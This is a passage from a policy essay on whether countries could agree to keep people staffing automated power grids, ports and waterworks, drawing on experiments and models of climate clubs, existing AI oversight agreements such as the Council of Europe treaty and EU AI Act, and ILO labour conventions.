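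Every group began with five rounds of the ordinary game. The groups then voted four times, each time choosing the game for the next five rounds. Under a unilateral rule, one vote moved the whole group into the linked game, and everyone could still play either card. A multilateral rule worked like a treaty with a minimum participation clause. The linked game needed three votes out of five when trade was worth a lot and four when it was worth little, and anyone who voted for it had to play red for the next five rounds. Twenty groups played under each combination of rule and trade value.

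| Value of trade, and rule | Groups that linked, first vote | Groups that linked, last vote | Red cards in linked groups, after first vote | Red cards in linked groups, after last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, unilateral | 80% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| High, multilateral | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Low, unilateral | 100% | 75% | 58% | 72% |
| Low, multilateral | 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% |

Before any vote, players chose red 40 to 46 per cent of the time, so linking usually helped. The exception was the unilateral rule with low trade gains, where all twenty groups linked at the first opportunity and their average earnings fell from 11.3 tokens a round to 10.8. After such a failure, groups under the unilateral rule either kept failing or gave up on the link in 15 of 18 cases. Under the multilateral rule, many groups that refused to link at first linked later, and nearly all of them then cooperated.

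The remaining 200 students voted by majority but made no commitment to play red. With low trade gains, only 40 per cent of their groups linked at the last vote. The published version, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2022), concludes that a link needs both majority agreement and a commitment by that majority. For a staffing rule, this favours a treaty with a ratification threshold over a non-binding conference vote.

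A player could not lose by voting for the link under the multilateral rule, yet most groups with low trade gains rejected it at first. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that some players expected the others to choose cards roughly at random in either game, which makes the ordinary game look better. Players were more likely to vote for the link if the rest of their group had cooperated little in the opening round. Governments might similarly accept a binding rule only after a voluntary one has failed.

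The experiment used students in place of governments, and a bad round cost them less than a euro. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. A more serious problem is that the experiment removed several decisions that a real club would leave to its members. The software made players keep their promise to play red. It also imposed the trade losses automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to punish an outsider at a cost to themselves. All players had the same payoffs, and after each round everyone could see how the others had played.

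Barrett and Dannenberg justify enforcing the promise by arguing that international law obliges states to carry out treaties in force, and that getting states to join is harder than getting members to comply. Their argument is more convincing for tariffs, which exporters notice at once, than for rules on staffing a control room at night, where violations are harder to see.

### Fifteen regions and a uniform tariff

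The students could read their payoffs from a table, but a government would have to estimate its own from data on trade and costs, as Nordhaus (2015) did for carbon in *Climate Clubs*. His model divides the world into 15 regions, including the United States, the European Union, China and India. Club members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and put the same percentage tariff on everything they import from outsiders. Each region weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the climate damage it avoids and the effect on its trade. Nordhaus ran the model for 44 combinations of four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent.

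Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because he wanted to make countries join. A duty based on the carbon in each product would miss most emissions. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so such a duty would barely affect its coal plants. A charge on electricity from unstaffed power stations would fail for the same reason. With a uniform tariff, customs officers would also need to know only which country the goods came from, not how a port had handled each container. But he thinks it would require amendments to trade law.

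He gives the example of the United States deciding whether to join a club of the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club put a 4 per cent tariff on outsiders. Participation across the model looks like this.

| Carbon price per tonne | No tariff | Low tariffs | Higher tariffs |
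|---|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | No region | Most or all | All |
| $25 | No region | 9 regions at 1% | All |
| $50 | No region | About 3 at 2%, in shifting groups | 13 at 6% |
| $100 | No region | Few | About 4 at 9%, in shifting groups; not all even at 10% |

At the two lower carbon prices, a tariff of about 2 per cent is enough to get every region to join. At $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than cut their emissions so deeply, because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive without raising the cost of staying out. At medium tariffs, the $100 target even produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target. Bourany (2024) finds the same tension between a high carbon price and wide membership in a model where the tax, the tariff and the members are chosen together. A few countries with high carbon taxes can cut their own emissions a great deal, but that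 doesn't reduce global emissions enough.

A strict staffing rule would probably run into this limit sooner than a weak one. A graduated tariff is one possible compromise. *AI4GCC* (2023) describes a simulation with a club for each level of effort, in which states that do less face higher minimum tariffs from those that do more. A country that required manual drills but set no staffing floor would then face a tariff, but a lower one than a country with no rule. Nordhaus prefers a simple choice between joining and staying out because it makes countries concentrate on two policies.

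### If the outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders won't retaliate may make membership look more attractive than it is. In his American example, the United States gains $44.1 billion by joining, of which $36.7 billion comes from its tariffs on the remaining outsiders. Retaliation would have to cancel the full $44.1 billion before the United States did better outside. But the United States could also retaliate against the club if it stayed out, which would make staying out less costly than in the model. Weaker retaliation against members might then be enough to keep it out.

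Nordhaus varied the tariff rate that would be best for the importing country by a factor of six and found almost no change in participation. This makes uncertainty about that rate less worrying, but it doesn't test what happens when outsiders retaliate with their own tariffs.

In Barrett and Dannenberg's theory, which assumes identical countries, retaliation keeps all countries out of a club that only some would have joined otherwise.

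They also object that Nordhaus's results don't show how hard it would be to form a full club. His computer program starts with a list of members, picks a group of regions at random and switches them in or out if every region in the group gains. It repeats this until it finds no group that would gain by switching. In the ten-state example, such a program could move all ten states into the club in one step, because each would gain 15. Real governments have to coordinate that move themselves, and with low trade gains more than half the student groups under the unilateral rule failed to do so. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a full club would be stable than that governments would manage to form one.

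### Who starts the club

A later model, in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025), separates the effect of carbon border taxes from that of a club penalty. It covers many countries and industries and follows carbon through global supply chains. In the model, adding the best possible carbon border taxes to existing tariffs would achieve only 3.4 per cent of the carbon reduction possible under ideal worldwide carbon pricing, while a club that uses border taxes to penalise countries for staying out would achieve 33 to 68 per cent.

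The gap makes sense because the two measures reward different changes. An exporter can reduce an ordinary carbon charge by cutting emissions from the goods it sells abroad, even if the rest of its country changes nothing, but a club penalty ends only when the government changes its policy for the whole economy.

The range from 33 to 68 per cent depends on whether the European Union starts the club alone, with the United States, or with both the United States and China. All countries eventually comply in each case, so the difference must come from how strict the club's requirements can be. This is a problem for a club on automation, because the most useful founders would include the two racing states, the United States and China, which have the strongest reasons to stay out. A club founded by Europe alone might have to settle for a weak rule.

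Payments might bring in a reluctant state, but economists disagree about whether they would keep a club stable. *Climate Clubs and Carbon Border Adjustments*, a summary on Lashkaripour's website, says redistribution is needed to keep countries that would otherwise lose from carbon pricing. Nordhaus leaves payments out because they invite endless bargaining. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can rewrite the deal, two of them can take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them a better split, and so on. Another option is to put the shared rule into existing trade agreements. In *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026) are studying how this could work for carbon pricing.

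### What a model of automation would need

These models all deal with carbon, and adapting them to automation would first require estimates of what each country gains by automating. Nordhaus took his regional costs of cutting emissions largely from an engineering study by the consultancy McKinsey, and his results changed considerably when he varied a key cost parameter by a factor of three. The evidence on automation is much thinner and includes company claims, such as the report of 80 per cent fewer staff at one terminal. Savings on wages and higher throughput are also only part of what a state racing to automate thinks it would give up by accepting limits.

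Nordhaus's figures suggest how much a limit could cost a country before a modest tariff failed to persuade it to join. If every region but the United States had joined, a 2 per cent tariff would cost the country about $10 billion a year, less than a tenth of one per cent of its output at the time. A programme of manual drills might cost less than that. A broad limit on automating ports, factories and the grid could easily cost more, and an American government that believed automation would decide the AI race would be unlikely to give it up to avoid a $10 billion loss.

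The shared risk is harder to measure. Climate economists can put a price on the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, although the estimates Nordhaus cites range from $10 to $100. This price affected his results more than any other figure, while how he divided the damage among regions made almost no difference. A model of automation would therefore need some estimate of the total harm that one country's automated systems do to others, but could perhaps manage with a rough guess about who suffers it. Cotra and Lee's disagreement about when AI could do without people suggests how far apart such estimates would be.

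The model would also need an assumption about whether the harm grows steadily or arrives suddenly. Nordhaus left out catastrophic thresholds, and thinks a club facing one might survive the departure of one member but not of several at once. People who fear self-sufficient AI are worried about this kind of threshold.

Trade exposure is the easiest of the three to measure. The United Nations publishes figures on trade between countries, and economists have models of how tariffs affect national income. Someone would still have to add retaliation and update Nordhaus's data, which are from 2011. His model also treats each region's output as a single product, so it couldn't represent containers moving from a staffed hub port to an automated one nearby.

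It isn't clear whether anyone has tried to build such a model for automation. Nordhaus has made his files public, so a researcher could replace the carbon costs with a range of guesses about staffing and see which guesses change who joins.

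## Human oversight in existing international AI agreements

Governments would still need a text to sign, whatever a model of an automation club might show. The AI agreements they have reached so far mostly call for human oversight, and none sets a minimum number of staff for a power station, a port or a waterworks.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding treaty on AI. The treaty's one-sentence article on oversight requires each party to have measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". The article doesn't mention humans, so a government could probably comply by ordering audits of an unstaffed plant.

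The duty falls on governments, and how far it applies to a grid company depends on whether the company acts for a public authority. Governments must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. Under the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), these firms include those that provide public services under contract. For all other firms, each government chooses between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. Existing national rules or non-binding guidance may be enough.

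The treaty doesn't cover national defence, and a government need not apply it to AI that protects national security interests. A government could try to claim the security exemption for its power grid, although the explanatory report limits it to activities that actually relate to security. The treaty also covers only AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters seem to have been thinking of uses other than infrastructure, since the report's examples are decisions about welfare, credit, hiring and policing. But a grid isn't clearly excluded, because a blackout can kill people.

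The definition of AI leaves a larger gap, because the report distinguishes AI from simpler software that follows rules written entirely by people. A port that replaced its drivers with such software would fall outside the treaty, no matter how few workers it kept.

The treaty comes closest to a limit on automation in Article 16, which requires each state to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights. A state that makes this assessment and decides against a ban has still complied, so *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI blog, overstates the requirement when it describes the treaty as including a moratorium.

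Each party to the treaty must report to the others within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also appoint an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The treaty has no penalties, but if parties disagree about how to apply it, their conference helps them reach a friendly settlement.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not in force. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). They include the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The treaty needs five, including three from Council of Europe members, and then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, according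 to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Even if four more parties had ratified it at the end of October, it could not have taken effect before February 2027.

This minimum participation clause counts countries, regardless of how much infrastructure they run. Ratification by Andorra, San Marino, Liechtenstein, Montenegro and the EU would be enough to bring the treaty into force. A clause like this would give little reassurance to a port operator waiting for its competitors to sign.

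### The European Union's rule for high-risk systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) is a regional law rather than a treaty, but it binds companies directly in 27 countries. The uses of AI it classes as high-risk include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Ports and ships are not on that list, but the International Maritime Organization's new MASS Code has a chapter on oversight of autonomous cargo ships.

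Article 14 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The person in charge must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
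- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 also requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets the number of people needed to oversee a power grid, but Article 14 shows that legislators can write a staffing rule into AI law. When AI identifies a person from a face or another physical trait at a distance, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

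It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the software that runs a grid. The Act's definition of safety components includes those whose failure endangers people or property, which seems to fit such software. But the preamble describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors. A grid can't function without something to balance supply and demand, so the maker of an automated dispatcher could argue that its product isn't a safety component.

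For infrastructure, the maker checks its own system before selling it, with no outside assessor. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and breaches of these duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. None of this applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties, which for infrastructure now begin on 2 December 2027. The Act as adopted also exempts most systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A grid company that automates before that date may avoid the duties for years.

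### Principles, resolutions and a dialogue

The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the principles, organisations that build or run AI should provide safeguards such as a capacity for human oversight, and ways to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which 193 states adopted, calls on governments to make sure that a person or legal entity is always responsible for what an AI system does.

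UNESCO's text explicitly allows people to cede control in limited contexts because AI works better, as long as they make that decision themselves and keep ultimate responsibility. It also says that, as a rule, they should not cede decisions about life and death. A company that automated a waterworks and named a responsible director would probably be following the recommendation.

The UN General Assembly has used similar language. Its first resolution on AI, in March 2024, encourages human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions. In the Global Digital Compact, adopted that September, states promise to promote "robust" oversight. In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Human oversight is one of the dialogue's subjects, and states can raise a staffing rule there but cannot adopt one.

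These texts are not binding. They show that nearly every government will endorse human oversight when doing so requires no sacrifice. This is the outcome Barrett warned about, in which every country joins an agreement but its obligations are weak.

### Advice for industrial control rooms

The most specific text on infrastructure comes from cybersecurity agencies. CISA, the American agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 under the names of nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and generators.

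The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a human is in the loop. They distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations such as replacing a bearing, from active ones, which change how the plant runs. Engineers can put a passive system's recommendations through their normal approval process. An active system can let a problem escalate before anyone notices, so the agencies suggest requiring it to involve a person in certain situations, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor disagrees. They also conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

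The agencies warn that staff may lose manual skills and that false alarms may tire and distract them. They recommend training crews to check an AI's output against other evidence, including vibration, voltage and their own senses. They also say operators should be able to switch AI features off, and should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant goes back to running without it.

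This comes close to the tested manual fallback that the Effective Altruism Forum essay proposed, but CISA and its partners allow a plant to fall back on "traditional automation or manual" control, so an older computer program can take over instead of a crew. They also don't require a timed drill to show that the crew can cope. The document is voluntary and sets no staffing numbers.

Its authorship is still relevant to a future agreement. Agencies from seven governments co-wrote detailed advice on human control of power and water systems at a time when the United States was generally reluctant to accept binding rules. But all seven governments are close security partners, and it is easy to agree on advice that companies don't have to follow.

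### The call for red lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which civil society groups launched in September 2025, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including former heads of state and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The call doesn't mention infrastructure, and the campaign's FAQ mentions it only as a target for AI-driven cyberattacks.

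*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a blog post that accompanied the call and doesn't represent the OECD's views, goes further. Its examples of unacceptable uses include one line on "operating critical infrastructure without human oversight", the closest any of these texts comes to proposing an international ban on unattended infrastructure.

The idea doesn't seem to have caught on within the campaign. Its organisers report that the same six subjects came up independently at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. The automation of critical infrastructure was not among them, although someone worried about loss of control might have reason to raise it.

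The campaign proposes more ambitious enforcement than most of the texts that governments and their agencies have issued. It suggests a treaty, national regulators that can license AI and punish violations, and an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance.

| Text | Binding? | Covers infrastructure? | Oversight or staffing? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
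|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | On states that ratify, once in force | Only where human rights, democracy or the rule of law are at stake | Oversight, not necessarily by a person | National bodies, and other states through reports | Discussion |
| EU AI Act | Yes; these duties start in December 2027 | Safety components in power, water, gas, heating, road traffic and digital systems | Human oversight; no crew size for infrastructure | The maker, then national authorities | Fines |
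| OECD principles | No | In general terms | Human oversight | States review progress together | No penalty |
| UNESCO recommendation | No | In general terms | Human oversight and responsibility | States report on themselves | No penalty |
| UN resolutions | No | In general terms | Human oversight | Nobody | No penalty |
| Operational-technology guidance | No | Yes, directly | Human in the loop, fallback and skills; no crew size | The operator | No penalty |
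| Red-lines call | No, it is a petition | Only as a target of cyberattack | Neither | A proposed international body | Proposed penalties |

### One supervisor and an automated dispatcher

In a hypothetical control room for a national power grid, an AI dispatcher sets each power station's output and sends the instructions itself. One qualified engineer, who has never run the grid by hand, watches the screens on a night shift that five people used to work. She can override any instruction or press a button to switch the grid to an older program without AI.

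The Council of Europe treaty would have almost no bearing on a grid control room where an AI system dispatches power and an engineer supervises, because it tests whether the government has adequate oversight requirements somewhere in its rules. The room would satisfy the OECD principles and the UN resolutions, since the engineer can oversee and override the system. It might not fully satisfy UNESCO's recommendation, which generally reserves life-and-death decisions for humans. If power ran short, the system might have to cut off a district where people depend on breathing machines at home, which looks like such a decision. But grids have long had automatic relays that disconnect customers within moments to prevent a wider collapse, and waiting for the engineer to approve each disconnection could turn a local blackout into a national one.

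The control room would probably meet the AI Act's human oversight requirement from December 2027, assuming the dispatcher counts as a high-risk system. The engineer is competent and has both the authority and a button to stop it. But the Act requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and this is harder to show. If the dispatcher sends 400 instructions an hour, she has nine seconds to consider each one while also watching for anything unusual. A strict regulator might decide that nobody can oversee a system at that speed. A more lenient one would accept her monitoring the overall pattern and stepping in when an alarm sounds.

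Only the operational-technology guidance would give the company much to fix. The dispatcher actively controls the grid, and nobody approves its instructions before they take effect. The engineer never learned the manual skills that the agencies want operators to preserve. If the dispatcher were built on a large language model, the company would also be ignoring the agencies' firmest warning. However, the company could ignore all of this guidance without breaking any rule.

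If the company sent the engineer home and left the room empty, it would break the AI Act's duty to assign a competent person and cross the red line in the blog post. If it instead brought back two of her colleagues and had them practise running the grid by hand every month, the grid would be much safer in the event of a dispatcher failure, but this would make no difference under the Act, the treaty or the UN texts. Under these instruments, having one person differs from having none, but a crew that could run the grid is hard to distinguish from a single person who could only switch off the AI.

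Older electricity rules require a little more. North American reliability standards, which apply in the United States and much of Canada, require grid operators to staff real-time control positions with certified people, and a 2017 EU regulation requires training and certification for control-room staff. These rules apply whether or not the software in use counts as AI, but they don't set a crew size, so one certified engineer might be enough to comply.

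### A first step, or a licence to automate

People who want stronger rules can reasonably see these texts as a beginning. By its own terms, the Council of Europe treaty is a framework that states may supplement with further instruments, and its members can propose additions at their conferences. This approach worked for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required little more than cooperation from states, and the Montreal Protocol added cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. A legal article, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the treaty's principles, including oversight, could also shape how human rights standards develop.

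The AI Act offers a more direct route because it already requires supervisors to be competent and trained. A regulator could decide that only people who have run a grid by hand are competent to supervise one, which would bring in manual drills without a new law. The Act's two-person check for face recognition could be a model for a minimum crew requirement.

A framework agreement doesn't become a strict rule by itself. The 1992 climate convention was meant as a first step, and it led to the Kyoto Protocol, which had a penalty that countries could bargain away. Governments strengthened the ozone treaty because they had come to want the cuts. So far, governments that endorse human oversight have shown little sign of wanting larger crews.

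The opposing view is that oversight clauses make full automation easier. Once the law defines adequate human control as one competent person with a stop button, a company can dismiss everyone else and point to its compliance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies then legitimize flawed systems and let the institutions that adopt them avoid responsibility. In the grid example, the engineer with nine seconds per instruction would be an obvious person to blame for a blackout.

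Green studied government decisions about people, such as who gets bail or benefits. Bad decisions about a power grid, by contrast, often show up quickly in meter readings. An oversight clause also does harm mainly when it replaces a stricter rule or stops a government from adopting one. If a company was already free to leave its control room empty, requiring one supervisor adds a restriction.

The two binding texts, the Council of Europe treaty and the EU's AI Act, differ on whether a country may go further than they require. The treaty expressly allows any party to give wider protection, so a party could add a minimum staffing level. The AI Act exists partly to create a single market, and its preamble says it prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it. A company could cite that passage to challenge a country that required five people in the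 control room because the dispatcher was an AI. The Act does leave countries free to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers' rights better. A government that wanted a minimum staffing level would therefore face less legal risk if it put one in labour law, or in grid-safety rules that apply to any software, than if it tried to regulate the AI.

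## ILO labour conventions and supervision without sanctions

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency with 187 member states, has written treaties about work since 1919. Its founders wrote into its constitution that poor labour conditions in one country make it harder for other countries to improve theirs, a worry that port states would recognise today.

Governments share control of the drafting with employers and workers. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual International Labour Conference in Geneva. Delegates vote as individuals, so a trade unionist can vote against their own government. A convention passes with two thirds of the votes cast. The Conference can also adopt a recommendation, which is only advice.

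A government that votes for an ILO convention doesn't have to ratify it. It must put the text before its parliament, or whichever body makes the law, normally within a year. ILO practice doesn't let states ratify with reservations, which would exempt them from particular articles, so drafters tend to write exceptions into the convention itself.

Most ILO conventions enter into force a year after two states ratify them. This minimum participation clause is too weak to protect members from being undercut by states that haven't ratified. In the ten-state example, a treaty needed three members to achieve anything, and a trade club needed seven before a state gained by joining.

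### The eight-hour day

The ILO's first convention, adopted in Washington in 1919, limited industrial work to eight hours a day and 48 hours a week, with looser limits for Japan and British India. Czechoslovakia, Romania and India ratified it within a few years. Britain, Germany and Japan have never ratified it, nor has the United States, which joined the ILO only in 1934.

France had passed its own eight-hour law in April 1919, so ratification would have changed little in its factories. It still waited until 1927, and then ratified on condition that Britain and Germany did the same. Neither did, so the French ratification never took effect. Austria and Italy had attached similar conditions in 1924, and Latvia in 1925.

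A conditional ratification is a minimum participation clause that a state writes for itself and that names specific rivals instead of setting a number of members. It protected France, which could lengthen its working week if its competitors lengthened theirs, but it did much less to bring Britain in. In the ten-state example, requiring everyone to ratify works because every state prefers full cooperation to none, whereas France was only offering Britain a promise to keep a law that France already had.

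Competition only partly explains this case. The British government also objected to the overtime rules and said the text conflicted with agreements its railway unions had already signed. In 1926 the labour ministers of Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and Italy met in London to settle what the convention meant, but Britain still went on to ask for a revision. Belgium, a small country that depended on exports, ratified unconditionally that year. The convention also had no trade measure to support it, unlike the 1906 convention against white-phosphorus matches.

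Making ratification conditional on named rivals might work better for a minimum staffing rule in ports than it did for the eight-hour day. Factories across Europe competed with one another, whereas Rotterdam's serious competitors are a handful of ports along the same coast. The Netherlands could ratify on condition that Belgium and Germany did, and all three would know whose ratification they were waiting for.

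### What the ILO did about containers

The ILO came closest to addressing the kind of automation discussed here when shipping containers changed dock work. Dockers had loaded ships by hand until cranes began lifting whole containers in the 1960s. The ILO responded with the *Convention concerning the social repercussions of new methods of cargo handling* (1973), usually called the Dock Work Convention or Convention No. 137. Its preamble describes automation as likely to benefit the economy as a whole and calls for dockworkers to share in that benefit.

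The duties follow from that. A state that ratifies must

- keep registers of dockworkers, and give registered workers priority when there is dock work to do
- assure them minimum periods of employment or a minimum income, to an extent that depends on the country and the port
- review the size of the registers periodically, to match "the needs of the port"
- accompany any necessary cut in a register with measures that prevent or reduce the harm to dockworkers.

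The convention does not forbid machines or set crew sizes. The drafters plainly expected the registers to shrink, since they wrote a rule for reducing them. Another article requires governments to encourage employers and unions to cooperate in making ports more efficient. The Netherlands was a party to the convention when Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993, and Australia was a party when an automated terminal opened in Melbourne in 2017.

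Australia is still a party to the convention, so DP World's plan for automated trucks is a fair test of what the convention can do. The convention would not stop the plan, even if the Maritime Union is right that up to a thousand dockers would lose their jobs. Australia would have to ensure that the harm to dockers was reduced, either through the 28-hour week that the union wants or through other measures such as redundancy pay.

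The article on definitions may matter more. Each country decides who counts as a dockworker, after consulting employers and unions, and must take new cargo-handling methods into account. If Australia counted people who supervise trucks from a control room as dockworkers, registered dockers would have first claim on those jobs. The convention can influence who does the remaining work, but it doesn't control how much work remains.

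Few states accepted even these modest duties. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 25 ratifications, the last by Russia in July 2004. The Netherlands' withdrawal took effect in 2007, leaving 24 parties, including France, Italy, Spain and Brazil. The United States, China, Japan, Singapore, Germany, Belgium and Britain are not parties, so most of the world's busiest container ports lie outside the convention.

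A party can leave only by giving notice during one year in every ten, and must then wait another year. The latest window closed in July 2026, so a state that decides today to leave will stay bound until July 2036. A staffing treaty could copy this rule to make it harder for governments to change course quickly, but the rule may also deter them from joining a treaty about a technology that will look very different in ten years.

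Outdated conventions are a related problem. The ILO's *Information note on the progress of work and decisions taken* (2002) says that revised conventions have not always attracted many ratifications, so older versions stay in force beside them. In 2002 the ILO was still asking states to give up conventions on dockers' accidents from 1929 and 1932 in favour of one from 1979. A treaty that set the number of people in a control room would need a quicker way to change it.

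### A person to review the algorithm

The ILO's first binding rules on automated management are in the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), or Convention No. 193. Delegates negotiated it in 2025 and 2026, and the Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. It covers companies, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, that use automated systems to organise work on request.

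Platforms must tell workers, before they start, whether automated systems will monitor them or make decisions about their work. A worker significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for a written explanation. If the system has withheld a worker's pay, suspended their account or dismissed them, the worker can ask for a review. The platform must have "appropriate human involvement" in all of this.

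The text doesn't define that phrase. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the talks, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026) that it requires a person who can examine the facts and reverse the outcome, because a second automated check would repeat the logic of the first. That reading is sensible, but a government that prefers a weaker one will find little in the record to contradict it because, as De Stefano explains, the employer and worker spokespersons settled this article behind closed doors. The ILO had also planned a more detailed recommendation, but two weeks of talks produced agreement only on the convention, the World Employment Confederation reports in *ILO reaches compromise on digital platform work*. According to Bot Populi, several of the draft recommendation's transparency provisions disappeared.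 For instance, platforms don't have to disclose what their algorithms are designed to achieve or what part people play in decisions that look automatic.

These rules cover software that manages workers, but they don't stop a company from replacing workers with machines. If an algorithm dismisses a courier, a person must be involved in any review the courier requests. If the company replaces the courier with a delivery robot, the courier can get at most the same review and has no right to keep the work. The convention would not normally apply to a container terminal that uses software to schedule its own dockers, because the terminal isn't a platform. Most algorithmic management software falls outside the convention for the same reason. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* cites an OECD survey of 6,047 managers in which 90 per cent of those in the United States, and an average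 of 79 per cent in the European countries, worked at firms with at least one algorithmic management tool.

The vote gives some indication of which countries might accept a rule on automation. China, Japan, Germany and France voted in favour, the United States and New Zealand voted against, and Britain and India abstained, according to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* (2026). The American delegate said that Washington did not support prescriptive binding conventions in fast-evolving areas of the economy, and he would presumably have said the same about automated ports. China's vote is harder to interpret because voting for a convention does not oblige a country to ratify it, and China has never ratified the convention on dock work.

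MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu, of the employer-side law firm Littler, write in *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers* that the clauses on automated management were among the most heavily contested, partly because they arguably set standards for technology rather than labour. A staffing floor would be less open to this objection, since the number of people on a shift is clearly a labour question. But if its purpose were to keep a power grid safe, opponents could argue that energy regulators should set it.

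The new convention also needs only two ratifications and takes effect twelve months after the second, so it cannot enter into force before June 2027. Ratifying states may exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if they meet substantial problems, but they must consult employers and unions and give their reasons in their first report.

### From the first report to Article 33

Once a state has ratified, the ILO can put pressure on it in stages. Most cases never get past the first few.

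| Stage | Who acts | What can come of it |
|---|---|---|
| Regular report | The government, every three years for the most important conventions and every six for most others | A description of law and practice, on which unions and employers can comment |
| Committee of Experts | Independent lawyers who read the reports | Private questions, or published criticism |
| Conference committee | Government, employer and worker delegates | Public questioning of about two dozen governments a year |
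| Representation | A union or employers' organisation | A finding by a three-sided panel |
| Complaint | Another state that has ratified the same convention, a Conference delegate, or the ILO's Governing Body | Possibly a commission of inquiry |
| Commission of inquiry | Independent members whom the Governing Body appoints | Findings and recommendations, which the government may take to the International Court of Justice |
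| Article 33 | The Governing Body, then the Conference | A call for action to secure compliance |

The first two stages are routine. For example, the experts' 2026 report comments on how Nepal applies four conventions, including those on child labour and collective bargaining (Diplomat Nepal, 2026). At the Conference that June, delegates reviewed 23 countries one by one and held special sittings on Belarus and Myanmar, according to the ILO's *International Labour Conference ends with adoption of the first Convention* (2026). A labour minister has to attend and answer in front of unions from their own country.

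Union reporting makes the ILO system useful for monitoring a staffing rule. A government that wants to hide an empty control room will leave it out of its report, but the people who used to work there and their union will know, and the union can send its own comments to the ILO without waiting for the government. None of the treaty models in the earlier sections had informants inside each member state. These informants are useful only where unions are free to speak, and a union eventually has no members left who can report on an unstaffed site.

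Article 33 of the ILO's constitution is the last resort against a government that ignores a commission of inquiry. The 1919 version let the ILO name economic measures against an offender. A 1946 amendment replaced that power with whatever action the Governing Body thinks "wise and expedient", which the Conference can only recommend to others.

The new wording went unused for more than fifty years. In 1998 a commission of inquiry reported that Myanmar's army was imposing forced labour on a large scale, and in June 2000 the Conference asked ILO members to review their dealings with the country to make sure they were not abetting it. The generals let in an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and agreed in 2007 to a procedure for victims to complain. The Conference lifted its measures in 2012 and 2013, after the political opening. The ILO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much,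 because the United States had banned imports from Myanmar in 2003 and other governments had also imposed sanctions.

The Conference took longer to invoke Article 33 against Belarus. A commission found in 2004 that the state was interfering with independent unions, but the Conference did not invoke the article until June 2023, a year after the country's supreme court had dissolved those unions. The European Union had already cited the commission's findings in 2007 when it withdrew trade preferences from Belarus, a penalty the ILO could not impose itself.

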